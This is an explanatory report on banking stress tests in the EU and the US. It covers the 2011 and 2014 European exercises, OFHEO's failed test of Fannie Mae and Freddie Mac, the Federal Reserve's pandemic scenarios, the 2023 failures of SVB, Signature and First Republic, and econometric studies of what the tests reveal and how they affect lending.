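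The central bank also included the cost of selling assets, which the European tests had largely ignored, and set separate targets to make the banks less dependent on short-term funding. The total was above the €18 billion to €23 billion analysts had expected but below the €35 billion the rescue had set aside for banks, according to ForexLive's *New Capital Injections To Give State Majority Stake In All Top Banks*. Like the US regulators in 2009, the Irish authorities could announce a large number because they had the money to cover it.

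### The recapitalisation of 2011 and the asset review of 2014

In October 2011, EU leaders backed a tougher requirement for about 70 banks. According to the National Bank of Belgium's *Capital buffer exercise 2011*, each bank had to reach a core capital ratio of 9% by the end of June 2012, after setting aside a buffer to reflect the market prices of its government bonds. The first estimate of the banks' total capital need was over €106 billion (European Banking Authority, *The EBA details the EU measures to restore confidence*, 2011), and the final estimate, in December, was about €115 billion.

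That is more than 40 times the shortfall announced in July, but the two figures measure different things. Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of 100 and core capital of 8.5. If it loses 1.5 in the July scenario, it ends with 7 and passes easily. The October rule has no scenario but requires 9, so the bank is 0.5 short, or 1.5 short if its government bonds are worth 1 less than it paid. The EBA had in effect replaced a forecast of losses with market prices and a higher target. This avoided arguments over whether a government would default, though a bank could also have met the target by lending less.

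Neither exercise checked the banks' loans. The European Central Bank did that in 2014, before it took over supervision of the euro area's largest banks. Its staff, national supervisors and outside auditors examined loan files and collateral at 130 banks, using the same definition of a bad loan at every bank. They cut the value of the banks' assets by €48 billion and reclassified €136 billion of loans and other exposures as non-performing. The ECB then applied the stress scenario, with a pass mark of 5.5%.

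The review found 25 banks short of capital by a combined €25 billion at the end of 2013. Twelve had already raised enough during 2014, leaving 13 still short by about €9.5 billion. The shortfalls were modest partly because banks had strengthened their balance sheets before the review. Dexia, now almost wholly state-owned, also had a shortfall, but its regulator ruled that it did not apply because state guarantees meant the bank would not have to sell its bonds at a loss (Reuters' *Belgian central bank clears two banks after failing ECB test*).

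### What the auditors found

The European Court of Auditors, which audits EU institutions, examined these tests twice. In 2014 it reported that the 2011 test had led banks to raise capital, but said such tests had limited value without a check of the assets behind the figures. It also found that the EBA had too few staff and too little legal authority to check results for itself.

Its 2019 report on the 2018 test repeated some of these criticisms. The adverse scenario was milder than the 2008 crisis and described an economic downturn rather than a shock that began inside the financial system. It was also relatively mild for some countries with weak economies and banks. The EBA chose banks mainly by size, which left out some vulnerable ones. It also still relied heavily on national supervisors and the ECB to check the results.

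### Banco Popular

By 2016 the EBA no longer set a pass mark. Banco Popular, a Spanish bank with a large stock of bad property loans, ended that year's adverse scenario with a CET1 ratio of 6.6%, which was low but above the 5.5% that investors commonly used as a benchmark. AIB did worse, at 4.3%, according to The Irish Times' *AIB and Bank of Ireland among worst performers in stress tests*.

Popular failed ten months later, while AIB stayed open. Popular announced further losses in early 2017, depositors began to withdraw their money, and on June 6 the ECB declared that the bank was failing because it could not meet its debts as they fell due. Overnight, EU authorities wiped out its shareholders and some of its bondholders and sold it to Santander for €1. A hurried valuation had estimated the bank's worth at between minus €8.2 billion and €1.3 billion.

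This was a smaller error than the one with Dexia, because the 2016 result had marked Popular as one of the weaker banks and private investors, not taxpayers, bore the losses. But both banks got into trouble mainly because doubts about their assets led to a loss of funding, which a test of capital does not measure. In 2019 the ECB ran a separate test of how long about 100 banks could keep paying out cash if they lost deposits and market funding.

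### The 2025 test

The 2025 EU-wide test covered 64 banks. Its scenario, with a 6.3% fall in EU GDP, was far harsher than those of 2010 and 2011. The banks' projected losses totaled €547 billion, and their combined CET1 ratio fell by 3.7 percentage points but stayed above 12%. In the 2023 test, the ratio fell by 4.6 points. The banks' higher earnings explain much of the improvement, as they do in the United States.

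Regulators have fixed several of the faults of 2010. CET1 is a much stricter measure than the old Tier 1, and the ECB checks the large euro-area banks directly and can inspect their loans. But banks still produce the first set of results with their own models, and they generally value bonds they plan to hold to maturity at cost, less a provision. The EU-wide test still measures capital and not cash.

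The euro area also has a fund, paid for by banks, to help deal with failing banks. Governments agreed in 2021 to back it with a common credit line, but Italy's parliament rejected the necessary treaty change in December 2023.

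## Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the pandemic and the 2023 bank failures

The Federal Reserve's 2009 test was the first to set capital targets for US banks, but the United States had already tried the method on two mortgage companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. They buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee them for investors. Under a 1992 law, their regulator had to base a capital requirement on a stress test, and both companies reported enough capital to meet it in every quarter from late 2002 to mid-2008. In September 2008 the government judged them insolvent and took control. They eventually needed $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

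### The test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept passing

The regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), took almost a decade to design the test. Each company needed enough capital to survive ten years of mortgage losses and large moves in interest rates, plus 30% for management and operating risks. In the test, house prices followed the path they had taken in Texas and three neighboring states from 1984 to 1993. OFHEO ran the test with much higher interest rates and again with much lower ones, and used the worse result. In a 2002 paper published by Fannie Mae, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and two co-authors concluded that a company meeting the standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency.

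Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, rebuilt the test for 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three-quarters of the companies' business. The test could have failed because its scenario was too mild or because the model that predicted defaults from it was wrong. To separate these possible causes, they gave OFHEO's model the house prices and interest rates that actually occurred, so any remaining error had to come from the model.

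OFHEO's model put the two-year default rate at around 0.5% in both 2007 and 2008, but the actual rate was about 2% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008. OFHEO had estimated the model from mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it, while borrowers' behavior changed. People who had borrowed more than 90% of a home's value were about four times as likely to default as people who had borrowed less than 60% in the data up to 2000, and 16 times as likely by the end of 2008.

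Re-estimating the model every quarter, using the latest seven years of data, cut the errors after 2006 by about half. Adding local unemployment and county house prices reduced them further. Credit scores and missing paperwork, both often blamed for the crisis, made little difference to the forecasts.

The law also set a fixed capital minimum of 0.45% of guaranteed mortgages. The table shows when each version of the test would first have required more than that.

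| | OFHEO's house price scenario | Actual house prices after 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | Early 2007 |
| Re-estimated, with extra variables | Late 2007 | Late 2006 |

Correcting the scenario alone would have brought the warning forward by three quarters, and so would re-estimating the model alone. OFHEO could have updated the model with existing data, but nobody knew that house prices would fall by 18%, rather than the 11% in the scenario. Frame and colleagues do not consider the scenario's smaller fall a flaw in itself, because a test strict enough to rule out every failure could do more harm than good. They do criticize the scenario's timing, because its house prices rose by 2% over the first ten quarters before falling, while mortgages are most likely to default in their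 first few years.

The choice of model also had a large effect on the amount of capital required. At the time of the takeover, under OFHEO's own house price scenario, the original model implied a need for capital equal to 0.51% of the mortgages, compared with 1.7% for the re-estimated model and 3.7% for the version with extra variables.

Even the best version of the test gave no warning before late 2006, because it covered only mortgages the companies already had. More than half of their mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. The test implied that the companies could have survived the same housing bust two years earlier with no capital, which Frame and colleagues find implausible. Congress's auditors had advised OFHEO in 2002 to leave out future loans, since any assumption about them would be speculative. But leaving them out meant assuming that the companies would stop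 taking on mortgages, which was also speculative and very optimistic. It also meant that the capital requirement would have risen sharply just as house prices were falling. To meet it, the companies might have had to cut back on mortgages, which could have made the housing bust worse.

OFHEO left the model alone because any significant change would have meant amending the regulation. The law required the test to be public, go through a formal comment process and be specific enough for anyone with the data to repeat, so OFHEO published every equation and parameter. Frame and colleagues think this turned the test into a "compliance exercise". The same worry has returned now that the Federal Reserve is publishing its own models.

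Politics probably played a part too. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent $172 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, and OFHEO depended on Congress for its annual budget. After OFHEO investigated Fannie Mae's accounts, a budget provision for 2005 withheld money until OFHEO's director was replaced. OFHEO therefore had little reason to propose a tougher model, whether or not the old one was public.

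### The pandemic and the February 2020 scenario

The Federal Reserve published its 2020 scenario in early February, a few weeks before the pandemic shut down much of the US economy.

| | February 2020 scenario | What happened in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Rises to 10% | Rose to 14.7% in April |
| GDP | Falls by 8.5% | Fell by about 9% |
| Share prices | Fall by 50% | Fell by about a third, then recovered by August |
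| House prices | Fall by roughly 25% | Rose by about 10% |

The pandemic downturn was worse than the scenario for jobs and slightly worse for output, but much milder for the value of banks' collateral. It was also shorter, with unemployment down to 6.8% in the last quarter of 2020, according to the Federal Reserve's *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test 2022* (2022).

Nobody knew in April that the recovery would be so quick. Federal Reserve staff wrote three harsher scenarios that month, each named after the shape of its recovery. In the V-shaped one, the economy recovered rapidly. In the U-shaped one, it stayed weak for longer, and in the W-shaped one, a second outbreak caused another slump. The Federal Reserve's *Assessment of Bank Capital during the Recent Coronavirus Event* (2020) gave the results in June, alongside those of the February scenario.

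| | Peak unemployment | Loan losses | Lowest combined CET1 ratio | Lowest ratio at the 25th-percentile bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February scenario | 10% | $430 billion | 9.9% | 8.0% |
| V-shaped | 19.5% | $560 billion | 9.5% | 7.5% |
| U-shaped | 15.6% | $700 billion | 8.1% | 5.5% |
| W-shaped | 16% | $680 billion | 7.7% | 4.8% |

The V-shaped recession had by far the highest unemployment of the three but did the least damage, because it ended sooner. Peak unemployment, which the Federal Reserve uses to set the severity of its scenarios, is therefore a poor guide to losses unless the recession is also long.

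Staff also had to adjust the method by hand. They added 12% to each bank's corporate loans to reflect the credit lines companies had drawn in March. They assumed that loans to hotels, restaurants, shops and travel companies had become riskier, because none of the 28 scenario variables captured a collapse in demand for particular services.

When the Federal Reserve (2020) announced the results, Randal Quarles, who then oversaw bank supervision, said that banks "can remain strong in the face of even the harshest shocks". That was true of the 33 banks combined, but not of every bank. In the W-shaped scenario, about a quarter of them would have had a capital ratio of 4.8% or less, close to the 4.5% minimum. The Federal Reserve did not name them. It suspended share buybacks, capped dividends and told every bank to submit a new capital plan.

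*Stress tests lack COVID-scale stress*, a post on the economics blog Money and Banking, quotes a remark that former Federal Reserve governor Jeremy Stein made that month: "I think the stress test has become something of a compliance exercise."

The Federal Reserve ran a second full test later in 2020. In the harsher of its two scenarios, unemployment rose by three percentage points to 12.5%, the smallest rise its policy allows. The Federal Reserve's *December 2020 Stress Test Results* (2020) projected losses of $629 billion and a fall in the combined CET1 ratio from 12.2% to 9.6%. The other scenario produced almost the same results. The actual ratio had risen from 12.0% at the end of 2019 to 12.7% by the third quarter of 2020, even though banks had more than doubled their reserves for bad loans. The Federal Reserve then let banks buy back shares again, within limits based on their recent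 income.

### How much did the banks' survival show?

The June analysis left out the government's support for borrowers. Congress raised unemployment benefits, sent money to households and paid for forgivable loans to small businesses. The Minneapolis Fed's *Pandemic relief supported the biggest banks through the downturn* estimates that this helped banks avoid up to $300 billion of loan losses, about 70% of the total in the February scenario. The Minneapolis Fed, one of the 12 regional Federal Reserve Banks, has long argued for higher capital requirements. In November 2020 the Federal Reserve warned that "the true status of credit quality is not reflected in loan delinquencies", as ABA Banking Journal (2020) reported.

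The evidence that banks could keep lending is no stronger. In the Minneapolis Fed's *Is the COVID-19 financial shock a good measure of bank strength*, Ron Feldman and Jason Schmidt find that without the government-guaranteed loans, banks' loan portfolios in the second quarter of 2020 would have been no larger than before the pandemic. Banks took little or no risk on those loans and collected $19 billion in fees for handling them.

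The banks would not necessarily have failed without help. The best available estimate, the June analysis, suggests that most would have stayed above the minimum and several would have come close to it. But that estimate came from models built on data in which unemployment never came near 15%. OFHEO's model predicted too few defaults because borrowers had become more likely to default than those in its data. In 2020 the Federal Reserve's models predicted too many, because the government was making many of the payments that unemployed borrowers would otherwise have missed.

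Support for the economy also helped to increase bank deposits, which grew by more than $3 trillion after the end of 2019, according to the Federal Reserve's *Banking System Conditions*. Some banks invested much of this money in long-term bonds when interest rates were close to zero.

### Three failures outside the test

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and their investors, and tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. Most of its deposits were above the government insurance limit. When interest rates rose in 2022, its bonds lost value and its customers, who were raising less money, began to draw down their deposits.

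On March 8, 2023, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2.25 billion of capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the day after, together about 85% of the bank's deposits. In 2008, depositors withdrew $19 billion from Washington Mutual over 16 days. California's regulator closed SVB on March 10. Signature Bank of New York failed two days later, and First Republic, which had made cheap fixed-rate mortgages to wealthy customers, failed on May 1.

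The Federal Reserve had not tested any of the three. SVB went untested largely because of a decision to test fewer banks. Until 2018, the annual test covered bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. A law passed that year raised the general threshold to $250 billion but let the Fed apply stricter rules to companies with at least $100 billion. In 2019 the Fed exempted companies below $100 billion and moved most of those between $100 billion and $250 billion to a test every two years.

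SVB's average assets passed $100 billion in June 2021, but its first test was not due until 2024 because new entrants also had a transition period. Under the older rules, it would have been tested every year from 2020, according to the Federal Reserve's review of the failure.

Signature and First Republic were outside the Federal Reserve's test because it applies to holding companies, and neither bank had one. Their federal supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), did not run its own test but required large banks to test themselves. By 2022 that requirement applied only to banks with more than $250 billion of assets (Reg Report, *FDIC jumps on stress-test bandwagon, releasing scenarios for banks with $250 billion*, 2022), and both banks were smaller. Reversing the 2019 decision would therefore have brought SVB into the Federal Reserve's test, but not Signature or First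 Republic.

### Falling rates in the scenario, rising rates in the world

Being included in the stress tests might not have helped, because the scenarios assumed that interest rates would fall. The table uses figures from the Federal Reserve's *2022 Stress Test Scenarios* (2022) and *2023 Stress Test Scenarios* (2023).

| | End of 2021 | 2022 scenario | End of 2022 | 2023 scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
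| 3-month Treasury rate | About 0% | Stays near 0% | About 4% | Falls to near 0% |
| 10-year Treasury yield | About 1.5% | Falls to 0.75% | Just under 4% | Falls by almost 3.25 points |

Even in the 2022 baseline, which followed professional forecasts, the 3-month rate reached only 1.5% by early 2025. The American Bankers Association's *2022 Stress Test Results and Emerging Headwinds* (2022) noted that mortgage rates were already about 5.8% in mid-June 2022, while in the severe scenario they peaked at 3.8%.

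According to CU Times' *Fed's Bank Tests Overlooked Risk of Rapid Rise in Interest Rates* (2023), the Federal Reserve had almost always combined a recession with falling short-term rates in its stress tests, with exceptions in 2013 and 2015. Treasury yields did rise in the 2022 global market shock, but that shock covers only trading positions. In February 2023, a month before SVB failed, the Federal Reserve published an exploratory market shock with higher inflation, which applied only to the very largest US banks.

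If SVB had taken the 2022 test, its bonds would have gained value in the scenario. Twenty years earlier, OFHEO had tested Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac against both rising and falling interest rates.

### Would a rate-rise scenario have caught SVB?

The answer depends on which losses the test counted. At the end of 2022, SVB had about $2.5 billion of unrealized losses on bonds it classified as available for sale, and it disclosed another $15.2 billion on bonds it planned to hold to maturity. The table shows what its capital would have been after tax. The last row applies the same tax rate to both kinds of bond.

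| Losses deducted from capital | CET1 | CET1 ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None, under the rules that applied to SVB | $13.7 billion | 12.1% |
| Losses on bonds available for sale | $11.8 billion | 10.4% |
| Losses on all bonds | About $0.5 billion | About 0.5% |

Under the rules before 2019, SVB would have had to count the losses in the second row, and its capital would still have been well above the usual requirement of 7%. Only a test that also marked down the bonds in the last row would have shown that the bank was nearly insolvent. The Federal Reserve's test does not mark down those bonds in any scenario.

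A test of rising rates might even have made SVB look healthier, since higher rates usually raise banks' net interest income, as a note on Publicnow (2024) points out about the Federal Reserve's later rate-rise scenarios. SVB's managers expected higher rates to increase its interest income until October 2022, when they told supervisors that this income would fall.

The test would not have included the run either. SVB's losses made it vulnerable, but it failed when it did because a small, closely connected group of customers withdrew their money at once. The 2019 changes also exempted SVB from the rule that requires some banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to get through 30 days of stress. The Federal Reserve estimated in its review that under the full rule SVB would have been short by about $8 billion in December 2022 and $14 billion in February 2023. Meeting that requirement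 would have made the bank stronger, but $14 billion would have covered only a few hours of the withdrawals on March 9.

A rate-rise test that counted every bond loss could still have helped if it had come early enough. In 2021 SVB could have sold shares at a high price, hedged against rising rates or bought shorter-term bonds. By March 2023 it was too late for an announcement to do much good. SVB announced how much capital it needed, and the announcement set off the run. Unlike the banks tested in 2009, it had no promise that anyone would supply the money if investors refused.

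### What supervisors already knew

The Federal Reserve's review, published in April 2023, blamed SVB's managers and board first. It also concluded that supervisors did not grasp how vulnerable the bank was and acted too slowly on the problems they found, and that the 2019 rules and a less assertive approach to supervision had weakened oversight.

The evidence of slow action is strong. SVB had breached its own limits on interest rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it dealt with a breach by changing its assumptions about how long depositors would stay, and over the same period it removed hedges against rising rates. In three successive annual examinations, supervisors noted weaknesses in how SVB managed this risk, but they did not issue a formal finding until November 2022. From July 2022, SVB also repeatedly failed its own tests of access to cash. Managers responded partly by making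 the tests' assumptions less conservative, and supervisors kept rating the bank's liquidity as satisfactory. When SVB failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had spent more than seven months drafting an agreement to make the bank fix some of the problems, but had not yet delivered it.

It is harder to know how much the change in policy mattered. Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and gather more evidence before acting, but no written policy required this. Barr, who led the review, had not been at the Federal Reserve when it made those changes and favored stricter rules. The Fed's independent inspector general also found, in its *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), that supervision had not kept up with the bank's growth and that examiners should have looked more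 closely at the risk from rising rates. The FDIC named poor management as the root cause of Signature's failure, according to a summary by the law firm Shearman & Sterling, *The Regulatory Post-Mortem Reports on Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank*.

### Scenario, model, coverage or follow-up

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac provide the clearest evidence about models, because Frame and colleagues could replace the default model while keeping the scenario the same. The pandemic is weak evidence about whether banks had enough capital, since most of the feared losses never occurred. It is better evidence about follow-up, because the Federal Reserve wrote new scenarios within weeks and restricted payouts while banks were still healthy. It could do this because it did not treat the February scenario as final.

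The gap in coverage is the most obvious fault in SVB's case, but perhaps the least important. Testing the bank in 2022 without changing the scenario would probably have produced a reassuring result, which supervisors could have cited as a reason to wait. Supervisors could have followed up better without a new test, because the breached limits and failed cash tests were enough to justify forcing SVB to reduce its risk in the summer of 2022, when it still had months to do so.

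## Statistical evidence on what the tests reveal and what they cost

Each of these failures has its own explanation, and a few cases can't show how informative the tests are in general. Economists have therefore looked for patterns across many banks. They have used share prices to see whether investors learned anything from the results, compared projected losses with later losses, and tracked how much tested banks lent.

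### How share prices react to the results

If a test's results give investors new information about a bank, the bank's share price should move when the regulator publishes them. But share prices move every day, so researchers first estimate how much a bank's shares normally move with the market. They call the difference between the actual movement and the expected one the abnormal return. If a bank's shares usually rise by 1.5% when the market rises by 1%, and they rise by 5% on a day when the market rises by 2%, the abnormal return is 2%.

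Morgan, Peristiani and Savino (2014), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test*, applied this method to the 2009 US test. They compared the nine listed banks found to be short of capital with the nine that were not, leaving out GMAC because it had no listed shares. The table shows average abnormal returns over three days around each announcement, from an earlier version of the paper, *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity* (Peristiani, Morgan and Savino, 2010).

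| | Banks short of capital | Other banks |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for the test, February 9–11 | −1.2% | −1.3% |
| Details of the Treasury's capital offer, February 23–25 | 24.6% | 1.9% |
| Method, April 23–27 | −3.9% | 3.2% |
| Results, May 6–8 | 12.8% | 3.1% |

Share prices reacted most in late February, ten weeks before the results. The Treasury had explained the terms on which it would supply capital, and Bernanke had told Congress he saw no reason to nationalize banks. Shares in the banks that later proved short of capital jumped, while the others barely moved, so investors must already have had a good idea which banks were weak. The reaction also supports the view that the government's promise of capital did much to restore confidence.

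The shares rose in May even though an order to raise capital is usually bad news for shareholders. The total shortfall was $75 billion, less than the $100 billion to $200 billion analysts had expected. To measure the surprise at each bank, Morgan and colleagues used its February return as a stand-in for the shortfall investors expected. Among banks with similar February returns, a shortfall larger by 1% of assets lowered the May return by 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points. They concluded that investors knew which banks were short of capital but not by how much.

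This evidence is fairly weak because there were only 18 banks and the result disappears without the February returns. The researchers also estimated how each bank's shares normally moved with the market using data from mid-2006 to mid-2007, before the crisis. By 2009 the shares of weak banks had probably become more sensitive to the market, so some of their apparent reaction to the test may have been a reaction to other news.

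Investors knew the dates of later tests in advance, and a result could be better or worse than they expected. If one bank's shares rise by 3% and another's fall by 3%, the average is zero, even though investors learned something about both. In *Evaluating the information in the federal reserve stress tests* (2017), Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner therefore measured the size of each abnormal return, regardless of direction. They compared 17 to 23 tested banks with 39 to 53 other large banks across nine announcements between 2009 and 2015.

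The average abnormal return, in either direction, was 2.75% at the tested banks and 2.38% at the others, according to the working paper by Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2015). At the tested banks, it was larger than usual on all nine dates and significantly so on seven. Among the untested banks, those whose shares usually moved with the tested banks' shares reacted most. This suggests investors were learning about the whole industry, perhaps because untested banks had made similar loans.

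Share prices might also have moved because the Federal Reserve had revealed how much a bank could pay its shareholders. Except in 2009, the results had little effect on the price of insurance against a bank's default, which depends less on dividends than its share price does. Flannery and colleagues suggest that investors thought the scenarios were too unlikely to affect the chance of default. Either way, the evidence that the later tests informed shareholders is better than the evidence that they informed creditors.

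Other studies have reached mixed conclusions. *Regulatory stress testing and bank performance* lists three studies of US tests that found significant market reactions and one that found none on the day of release. Of four studies of European tests, three found significant reactions and one found only a small effect on share prices. Some of the disagreement comes from averaging gains and losses, which can cancel out. The period over which returns are measured also matters, because a longer one includes more unrelated news, which makes a reaction to the test harder to detect. Flannery and colleagues mention that Fernandes, Igan and Pinheiro also ignored the direction of returns, but measured them over a longer period and found no significant effect.

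A market reaction doesn't necessarily mean that investors learned about a bank's loans. Niepmann and Stebunovs studied how banks adjusted their models between the 2014 and 2016 European tests and found that these adjustments explained differences in how markets responded to the 2016 results.

### Checking a forecast for a recession that didn't happen

The Federal Reserve's 2026 test projected that banks would lose 17.1% of their credit card loans if unemployment rose to 10%. If unemployment stays near 4.5% and losses are much lower, the projection could still have been right, because it was for a recession. Comparing it directly with losses in a normal year therefore doesn't test its accuracy.

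One solution is to rerun the model with the economic conditions that actually occurred, as Frame and colleagues did for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Outsiders rarely have the models that banks use in the European tests, so *Backtesting European Stress Tests* (Philippon, Pessarossi and Camara, 2017) instead used the published results to infer how sensitive each bank's losses were to the economy.

As a simplified example, suppose a bank projects losses of 1% of its loans if GDP grows by 1%, and 3% if GDP falls by 3%. Each percentage point of lost growth therefore adds half a point to its projected losses. If GDP actually falls by 1%, the projections imply a loss of 2%, which a researcher can compare with the loss the bank reports.

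Philippon and colleagues found that the projections were informative and, on average, unbiased. The losses they inferred predicted actual losses and how bank shares responded to economic news.

This is encouraging, but the errors at individual banks could still be very large. The method also depends on banks reporting their losses correctly, which Bankia did not do. If the actual economy falls between the baseline and the adverse scenario, the comparison reveals little about losses in a severe recession, when they may rise far more than in proportion to the fall in GDP.

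The 2011 European test allows a more direct comparison because a downturn followed within months. In slides on their research, Acharya, Engle and Pierret (2013) report that banks' projected losses were good predictors of their actual losses during the debt crisis. They argue that the official test went wrong in converting the projected losses into an amount of capital.

### Comparing the tests with market prices

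In the full paper, Acharya, Engle and Pierret (2014), *Testing Macroprudential Stress Tests*, they compare five US and European tests with a measure of their own. They estimate from past share prices how far each bank's shares would fall if the whole stock market dropped by 40% in six months. They then calculate how much capital the bank would need to return to a target ratio:

shortfall = k × (debt + V) − V

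V is the market value of the bank's shares after the crash. The target ratio, k, is 8% for US banks and 5.5% for European ones, whose balance sheets look larger under their accounting rules. Suppose a European bank owes €950 billion and its shares are worth €50 billion. If the crash would halve the value of the shares, V is €25 billion. The bank needs 5.5% of €975 billion, the sum of its debt and V. That is €53.6 billion, so it is short by €28.6 billion.

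For the listed European banks in the sample, the official shortfalls were €0.2 billion in 2010 and €1.2 billion in 2011, while the market-based figures were €796 billion and €886 billion. Much of the gap comes from the choice of target. The 2011 test required capital worth 5% of risk-weighted assets, which is only 2% of total assets for a bank with an average risk weight of 40%. The market-based measure requires almost three times as much before either method counts any losses. It also assumes a far deeper fall in share prices than the official scenario, in which they fell by 10% to 20% over two years.

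Comparing how the two methods rank banks is more useful, because the ranking doesn't depend on how strict each method is overall. A rank correlation of 1 means both put the banks in the same order, and −1 means one order is the reverse of the other. Acharya and colleagues report the following correlations with the market-based losses.

| | US 2009 | US 2012 | US 2013 | EU 2010 | EU 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
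| Projected losses | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Projected losses minus revenue | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.51 | −0.30 | −0.48 |

The official tests and market-based estimates ranked banks' losses in largely similar order, but the rankings were much less similar after the tests counted revenue. In Europe, the banks with the largest market-based losses tended to have the smallest net losses in the official test. Bank size explains part of this pattern, because the amounts are in dollars or euros and a large bank loses more than a small one in almost any recession but also earns more. Still, the second row suggests that optimistic revenue projections, as well as risk weights, may have contributed to the problem.

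Acharya and colleagues mainly blame the risk weights. When they based the 2011 requirement on total assets instead of risk-weighted assets, the shortfall rose from €1.2 billion to €390 billion, and the ranking of banks became much closer to the market-based ranking. This comparison is partly circular, because the market-based measure also ignores risk weights and penalizes banks with a lot of debt.

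The risk weights provide better evidence because they are percentages and so depend less on a bank's size. In 2011, Acharya and colleagues found no significant correlation between banks' average risk weights under stress and the market's view of their riskiness. The risk weights also did not predict how much banks' share prices fluctuated over the next six months. Three months before its rescue, Dexia was among the safest quarter of banks by risk weight but the riskiest quarter by the market-based measure. In a master's thesis, Bürger (2024) repeated the analysis for the 2018 European test and reached similar conclusions.

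The market-based measure isn't always stricter, though. Acharya and Steffen (2014) compared it with the ECB's 2014 review. They estimated that listed French banks would need €189 billion of capital in a crisis, while the ECB found no shortfall. For Greek banks they estimated €4.4 billion, about half the ECB's €8.7 billion.

Regulators could use market prices to check their stress test results cheaply every week. Basing capital requirements on those prices would be difficult, because banks would need more capital whenever their shares fell, which is when capital is hardest to raise. Market prices also don't cover unlisted banks or show which loans are causing the trouble. Acharya and colleagues recommend using market-based measures alongside the official test and adding a requirement based on total assets.

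### What tested banks did with their lending

Large banks fail too rarely for researchers to count how many failures the tests have prevented. Most studies instead examine whether tested banks take fewer risks, and whether borrowers face higher interest rates or get less credit as a result.

Much of this research is American. The US tests cover fewer banks than the European ones, which also include medium-sized lenders, as Camara explains in *Ten years of bank stress tests in Europe and the United States* (2025). Researchers therefore have more untested banks to compare with tested ones in the United States.

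Stress tests could make banks more or less cautious. A bank that expects a bad result to limit its dividends has a reason to avoid risky loans, but a bank that has to hold more capital might look for riskier loans that pay more. Acharya, Berger and Roman (2018), in *Lending implications of U.S. bank stress tests*, compared these two possibilities and found evidence that the tests made banks more cautious. Tested banks reduced their lending, particularly to relatively risky borrowers.

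Cortes, Demyanyk and colleagues (2020), in *Stress tests and small business lending*, also found that the banks most affected by the tests moved credit from riskier local markets to safer ones and charged more for small loans. Interest rates rose mainly where these banks had branches, while lending fell most in risky places where they had none. Cortes and colleagues think that banks with local knowledge could set interest rates to account for the extra capital a loan required, and that banks without it left the market.

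By contrast, Flannery and colleagues found no significant change in the mix of loans at tested banks, probably because they had only each bank's totals for broad types of loan. If a bank replaces a $10 million loan to a struggling restaurant chain with a $10 million loan to a profitable manufacturer, its total business lending stays the same but its risk falls. Studies of individual loans or local markets can detect this kind of change.

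Findings conflict more directly on total lending. Shahhosseini, in *Capital Requirements and Banks' Behavior*, used the Federal Reserve's rule for selecting banks to estimate the effect of being tested. Tested banks met their higher requirements by issuing shares, and their overall lending increased. Bassett and Berrospide (2018), in *The Impact of Post Stress Tests Capital on Bank Lending*, compared the capital implied by the Federal Reserve's test with that implied by each bank's own models. They found little sign that the extra capital slowed lending growth.

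Comparing tested banks with untested ones captures every effect of being in the test, including closer supervision, but it can also include the effects of other rules that were being phased in at the same time and applied mostly to large banks. Bassett and Berrospide measure only the extra capital, so they could miss a bank that avoided risky borrowers because supervisors had criticized its planning.

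Research on large corporate loans found that scrutiny of banks' risk management and capital planning discouraged excessive risk-taking, and that higher capital requirements did not substitute for that scrutiny. If so, the Federal Reserve may have given up a useful part of the test when it stopped objecting to the quality of banks' capital plans.

### Where the borrowers went

A cut in lending by tested banks harms the economy less if other lenders make those loans instead. In a town with one tested bank and one small bank, for example, total lending falls by less if some borrowers switch to the small bank.

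| | Loans before | Loans after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested bank | 50 | 40 | −20% |
| Small bank | 50 | 58 | +16% |
| Both | 100 | 98 | −2% |

A study of the tested bank alone would find a 20% cut in lending, while a study of the whole town would find only a 2% cut. Comparing the two banks would give a difference of 36 percentage points, which exaggerates the effect because the small bank gained most of the lending that the tested bank gave up.

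Cortes and colleagues found a similar pattern in small business lending. The tests did not reduce total credit, and smaller banks gained market share in areas that had relied on tested banks. The tests therefore probably hurt borrowers in these areas mainly through higher interest rates and the trouble of finding a new lender, although some groups could have lost credit without the total falling. Research on US counties found that young companies' share of jobs fell further where tested banks had a larger share of the market. Many new businesses borrow against the owner's home, and small banks may be slow to replace those loans.

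The effect on financial stability depends on which lenders took over. Many small banks can make the same mistake, but the failure of any one of them would do less damage than the failure of JPMorgan Chase. Small banks also remain under ordinary supervision and have insured deposits.

The effect of stress tests on lending by private credit funds and other nonbanks is harder to assess. These lenders have grown quickly, but they might have done so anyway, since other capital rules also made some loans less attractive to banks. The studies of small business lending provide much better evidence of a shift to smaller banks than to nonbanks.

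Some of the risk may also return to the tested banks. If a bank stops lending to a risky company but lends to a fund that lends to that company, the fund's investors take the first losses. The bank loses money only if those losses are large, so this is usually safer for it than lending to the company directly. But in its stress test, the Federal Reserve then has to estimate losses on the loan to the fund, which depend on companies whose finances the bank may never have examined.

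## Publishing the models and the risk of gaming

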